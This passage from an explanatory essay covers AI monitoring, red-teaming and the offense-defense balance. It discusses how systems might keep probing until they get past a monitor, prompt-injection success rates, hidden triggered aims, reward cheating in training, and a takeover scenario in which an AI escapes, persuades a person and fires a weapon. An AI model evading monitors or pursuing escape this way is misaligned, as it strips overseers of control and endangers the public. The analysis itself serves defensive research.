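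They then let testers who could see all of the monitor's workings attack it for two months, and used the results to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt on different accounts, but this benefit shrank as harmless traffic grew. A developer watching its own agents would at least know which records came from the same system.

Developers can also intervene before a system starts work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked training tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating and monitored the model's behavior during training. It has also deliberately trained misaligned models to study how misalignment arises. If a system misbehaves, the developer can stop every copy, go back to an earlier version or retrain it. But if the developer retrains a system until the monitor stops flagging it, the monitor becomes part of the training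 signal. The system can then keep trying to get past the monitor after failed attempts, as a researcher attacking a defense can.

These powers help only if the developer uses them well. Anthropic reported in its update that its checks had found many faulty training tasks but missed others, and that it had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged the overall risk very low but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it then found.

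A gap in a safeguard can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, describes a classifier gap that lasted eleven months before Anthropic discovered it. The gap led the company to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a monitor doesn't cover some part of a system's work, d is zero there, however well the monitor performs elsewhere.

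### The attacker is exploitable too

A system that attacks its monitor is usually a neural network itself, with the same kinds of weaknesses. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through a graphical interface, a prompt injection worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Later models have improved, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a prompt injection test by Gray Swan. But *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found working jailbreaks for Fable 5, the more heavily guarded version of Mythos 5.

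The developer can attack its own system under the conditions that researchers usually have. It can attack a frozen copy as often as it likes, read the weights, and erase the copy's memory after each attempt. If one test situation in 10,000 would expose a hidden aim, 50,000 independent tests would have about a 99.3% chance of exposing it at least once. The tests have to be substantively different, though, and some have to include whatever sets off the behavior, such as the trigger phrase in Canale's experiment.

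Safety researchers disagree about whether it is good for AI systems to stay exploitable in this way. One argument in favor is that developers could use a jailbreak to question a system they distrust, for example about whether it has broken into a server. Adversarial inputs might also help people stop a system that no longer follows instructions.

The argument against leaving these weaknesses in place is that criminals, hostile governments and other AI systems could use them too. One compromise would be to make systems robust in general but leave a few weaknesses that only the developer knows about, possibly hidden by cryptographic methods. An outsider who learned the secret would gain the same control as the developer.

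It is also unclear how long such weaknesses would remain useful to developers. Developers would need them most if a system began to retrain itself without permission, but by then it might be able to find and remove them. Before then, developers can usually switch the system off or retrain it. The weaknesses might still give early warning of hidden aims, but the risk from outside attackers lasts as long as the system is in use.

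## What does the theory of offense and defense predict when both sides have AI?

As AI improves, attackers and defenders both get better at finding weaknesses, and defenders also get better at fixing them. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the concept to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis.

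Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait. States can protect themselves without threatening their neighbors when defense is cheaper, but when attack is cheaper, rivals have reason to fear each other's weapons even if neither wants a war.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a moderate advantage for attackers is worst for everyone. States then pay for large armies to deter attacks, and the wars that still break out are large. A strong advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker. The argument applies more to AI systems with rival owners than to a system and its monitor, because the same company pays for both.

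Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the amount an attacker must spend to succeed, divided by the amount the defender has spent. That ratio can change as both sides spend more. AI could make it change quickly, since running more copies of a program is much cheaper than raising an army.

### More effort on both sides

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, this often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their models has a border with ten crossing points, where the attacker needs twice as many soldiers as the defender to break through.

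Suppose there are ten points to defend, each side can fit at most 1,000 soldiers at a point, and each defender stops two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. With 2,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker fills two points. The 200 defenders at each stop 400 attackers, so 600 get through at each point, or 1,200 in all. With 4,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker fills four points, but there are now 400 defenders at each, so only 200 attackers get through at each point, or 800 in all. With 5,000 on each side, the 500 defenders at each point stop all 1,000 attackers there.

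Software flaws follow the same pattern. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds and fixes D, the attacker can expect to hold

$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

unfixed flaws. Suppose there are 20 flaws and each side has the same probability q of finding any one of them. The attacker then holds a given unfixed flaw with probability q(1 − q), and its chance of holding at least one is

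$$1-\big(1-q(1-q)\big)^{20}$$

| Chance that a side finds a given flaw | Unfixed flaws the attacker holds, on average | Chance that it holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 97% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more unfixed flaws to use. Once both sides find most of the flaws, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. But until the defender has found almost all of the flaws, an attacker who needs only one still has a good chance of finding one that isn't fixed.

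Reaching that point can take a lot of work. If each round of searching has a 5% chance of finding each undiscovered flaw, a side finds half of the flaws in about 14 rounds, 90% in 45 and 99% in 90. Both sides would have to go from one round to 90 to bring the attacker's chance down from 62% to 18%, and it would be above 62% for more than half of those rounds.

The cost ratio also changes as the defender finds more flaws. Suppose the attacker wants to hold one unfixed flaw on average, and each discovery costs both sides the same. If the defender finds 10 of the 20 flaws, the attacker needs to find only two, so the defender spends five times as much. If the defender finds 19, the attacker has to find all 20, so the two sides spend nearly the same amount.

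### Do the flaws run out?

The model assumes a fixed number of flaws, but real software keeps changing, which adds new ones. Suppose that each month developers add 10 flaws and find and fix a share d of the existing ones. The number of flaws settles at 10/d, where fixes match additions. That is 100 flaws if d is 10% and 20 if d is 50%. Better searching lowers this number but never brings it to zero, and AI that speeds up programming might also add flaws faster.

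AI has sped up repairs. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This doesn't show that the flaws are running out, since a very large supply would also produce record numbers of fixes. A fall in discoveries despite more searching would be better evidence.

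If there are enough flaws to find, the defender's search hardly matters. Suppose there are a million flaws and each side finds 1,000. On average, the two sides have only one flaw in common, so the attacker can still use 999. If both sides find a hundred times as many, the attacker can still use 90,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a similar argument that the security researcher Eric Rescorla made about software in 2005, and their model leads to the same conclusion when both sides search little.

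The evidence about trained networks is indirect, but much of it suggests that they have many vulnerabilities. Retrained attackers beat every repaired version of KataGo, and the best image classifiers are still much less accurate under attack.

A single flaw in a network is also hard to define. A programmer who fixes a bug can often point to the faulty line and check that the new one works. Retraining a network on an input that fooled it changes weights that the network uses for many other inputs. The change may leave the network open to close variants of the same attack or create new failures elsewhere.

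Defenders can still gain if the flaws never run out but become much harder to find. In the scaling experiments, adversarial training increased the compute attackers needed, though by a smaller proportion than developers increased their own. The outcome then depends on how many flaws an attacker can find on a realistic budget. More capable AI could increase that number by finding flaws that nobody could find before, so defenders might search much better and still not find a larger share of the flaws that can be found.

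A monitor that makes occasional mistakes may be closer to missile defense, which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect to favor attackers more and more as both sides grow. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles, a defender fires D interceptors and divides them evenly among the missiles, each interceptor hits with probability P, and a missile that gets through hits its target with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

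$$Q\,A\,(1-P)^{D/A}$$

With P = 90% and Q = 50%, ten missiles against ten interceptors score 0.5 hits on average, and 100 against 100 score five. Hits keep rising even when the defender matches every new missile, because each new interceptor can miss. Likewise, if a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions, an AI system that attempts ten times as many will get ten times as many through, even if the company checks every one.

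The comparison leaves out what happens after a detection. An interceptor stops one missile, whereas a company that catches one harmful action can shut down every copy of the system. The models in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper have a single round, so they can't represent this. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds would usually leave their results unchanged, but they had not explored this in depth.

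Developers can also remove opportunities for attack instead of searching for flaws, as CaMeL does by fixing an agent's steps in advance.

### Defenders everywhere

A hostile AI system might run thousands of copies of itself in banks, factories and power companies, but defenders could run thousands of copies of their own AI too. Most of those organizations want their systems to keep working, so they would have AI looking for intruders wherever an intruder might go. If trustworthy systems already did most of the useful work, a hostile one would also find it harder to earn money or gain access by doing a job. OpenAI makes a narrower argument, that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do.

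In the border model, though, a defender with as many soldiers as the attacker can still lose. With 2,000 soldiers on each side, the defender has soldiers at every crossing, but 1,200 attackers still get through because they are concentrated at two points. With equal numbers, the defender wins only once it is strong enough at every crossing. A hostile AI system can also steal money and computing power without waiting for anyone to offer it work.

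Every AI system that helps with defense is also a target. For example, an attacker can use prompt injection against an agent that reads a company's email to look for fraud. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, warn that modifying AI systems for new uses can introduce vulnerabilities and give attackers more to target. They also think attack often needs less coordination than defense, because defenders have to protect many systems and keep adapting to new threats.

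Copies of one model also share weaknesses. Suppose 100 defending systems each have a 1% chance of falling to a particular attack. If their weaknesses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one falls, but almost no chance that they all do. If they are identical copies facing the same input, there is a 99% chance that none falls and a 1% chance that all 100 do. Defenders who fear a total loss would therefore do better with several different models. An attacker that runs many copies of itself has the same problem.

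On the other hand, the defender benefits when both sides use similar search tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender will have fixed more of the ones the attacker finds. Suppose each side finds 4 of 20 flaws, and the defender fixes those it finds. If the searches are independent, an average of 3.2 of the attacker's 4 flaws remain unfixed. If the defender has found 60% of the flaws the attacker finds, the average falls to 1.6.

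Defenders also work under rules that attackers ignore. A security company generally can't break into someone else's server to shut down a hostile program, and even a government may need legal authority to do it. But defenders have lawful access to money and staff, and can ask the police for help. A company has broad authority over its own AI system, so legal limits matter less when it monitors that system than when AI systems with different owners are in conflict.

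Automated defense has practical limits even inside a company. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by the NCSC's Dave Chismon that attack suits automation better than defense because an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit worked. Defenders often can't tell whether a change has worked, and a bad change can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. A monitor that can halt a company's AI agents has the same problem, since stopping them by mistake may be expensive.

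### One lost domain

A hostile AI system might attack computer networks, create a disease, manipulate people or seize physical infrastructure. A 2025 essay on defending against AI takeover proposed a "single domain theorem", which holds that the entire defense fails if the attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough to take over.

This follows from its assumption that victory in one domain is enough. If it is, strong defenses in the other domains don't help. Suppose there are five domains and each defense has an independent 95% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is about 77%.

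The assumption is much harder to establish. Breaking into a power company's network doesn't by itself give an attacker control of a country, because engineers may be able to disconnect the damaged parts and restore service. A deadly enough disease might come closer to meeting the assumption, but an AI system would probably still need laboratories and people to make it.

In the essay's example, an AI system escapes from its training environment, persuades a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire it again. Defenders could stop this by keeping the system contained, by training staff to refuse such requests, or by keeping the weapon off the network. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the example doesn't show that skill in a single domain is enough.

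More generally, an attacker needs only one working route, but has to get past every barrier on it. If there are k independent routes with m independent barriers on each, and the attacker gets past any barrier with probability p, its chance of success is

$$1-(1-p^m)^k$$

With ten routes and p = 30%, the attacker succeeds 97% of the time if each route has one barrier and about 8% of the time if each has four. Adding barriers can therefore make up for having many routes to defend. As with layered safeguards, shared weaknesses would reduce the benefit.

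Corsi and colleagues note that an AI system can favor attackers in one area and defenders in another. The theorem is therefore a useful warning against judging safety by an average across areas. Defenders should look for any area where a single failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, and put more barriers there.

### What cyberattacks can show

Lohn's review collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers.

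| In favor of defenders | In favor of attackers |
|---|---|
| They shape the digital terrain | They need only one success |
| They can make systems resilient | They choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can provide local resources | They choose their own goals |
| Attackers must get through every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders need their systems to be reliable |
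| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | The same weaknesses recur among defenders |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Connected systems have weaknesses as a whole |

Lohn concluded that AI will strengthen some of these arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. Several of them also change when the attacker is a company's own AI system. For example, such a system can't choose an easier target, because it can't swap its monitor for a weaker one. But the company still needs reliability, so it can't halt all work at every alarm.

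Recent tests show how quickly AI attackers have improved. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke through without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

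The models' cyber safeguards were off, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had said its earlier simulations were easier targets than real networks because they lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. The Zero Energy test improved the attacker and kept the defense fixed, so it can't show what happens when both sides improve.

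GPT-6 Astra did less well on real software and hardware. In tests by the security company Irregular, it solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The scaling model favors defenders when AI can find nearly all flaws. These rates don't measure what share of all flaws a model can find, but they give no sign that AI is close to that point.

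A network's design can limit what an intruder can reach after breaking in. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test in which an AI model took over a deliberately exposed machine and extracted credentials but could not reach the protected parts of the network. The account comes from the security vendor Zero Networks, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

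Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Finding flaws therefore doesn't protect anyone who is slow to fix them. In the example with 20 flaws, the attacker has an 18% chance of success when both sides find 99% of flaws and the defender fixes everything it finds. That chance rises to 99% if the defender fixes only 80% of the flaws it finds in time. A company can update its own monitor faster than thousands of organizations can update their software, but it still has to find a fix that works.

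Defenders can also benefit from getting a new model first. If they use it to find 90% of the 20 flaws while attackers with an older model find 20%, the attackers have a 33% chance of knowing about at least one unfixed flaw. If the attackers then get the new model and also find 90%, while the defenders find no more, the chance rises to 85%.

This head start has been getting shorter. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found models anyone can download trail the best closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI cautions that these figures don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
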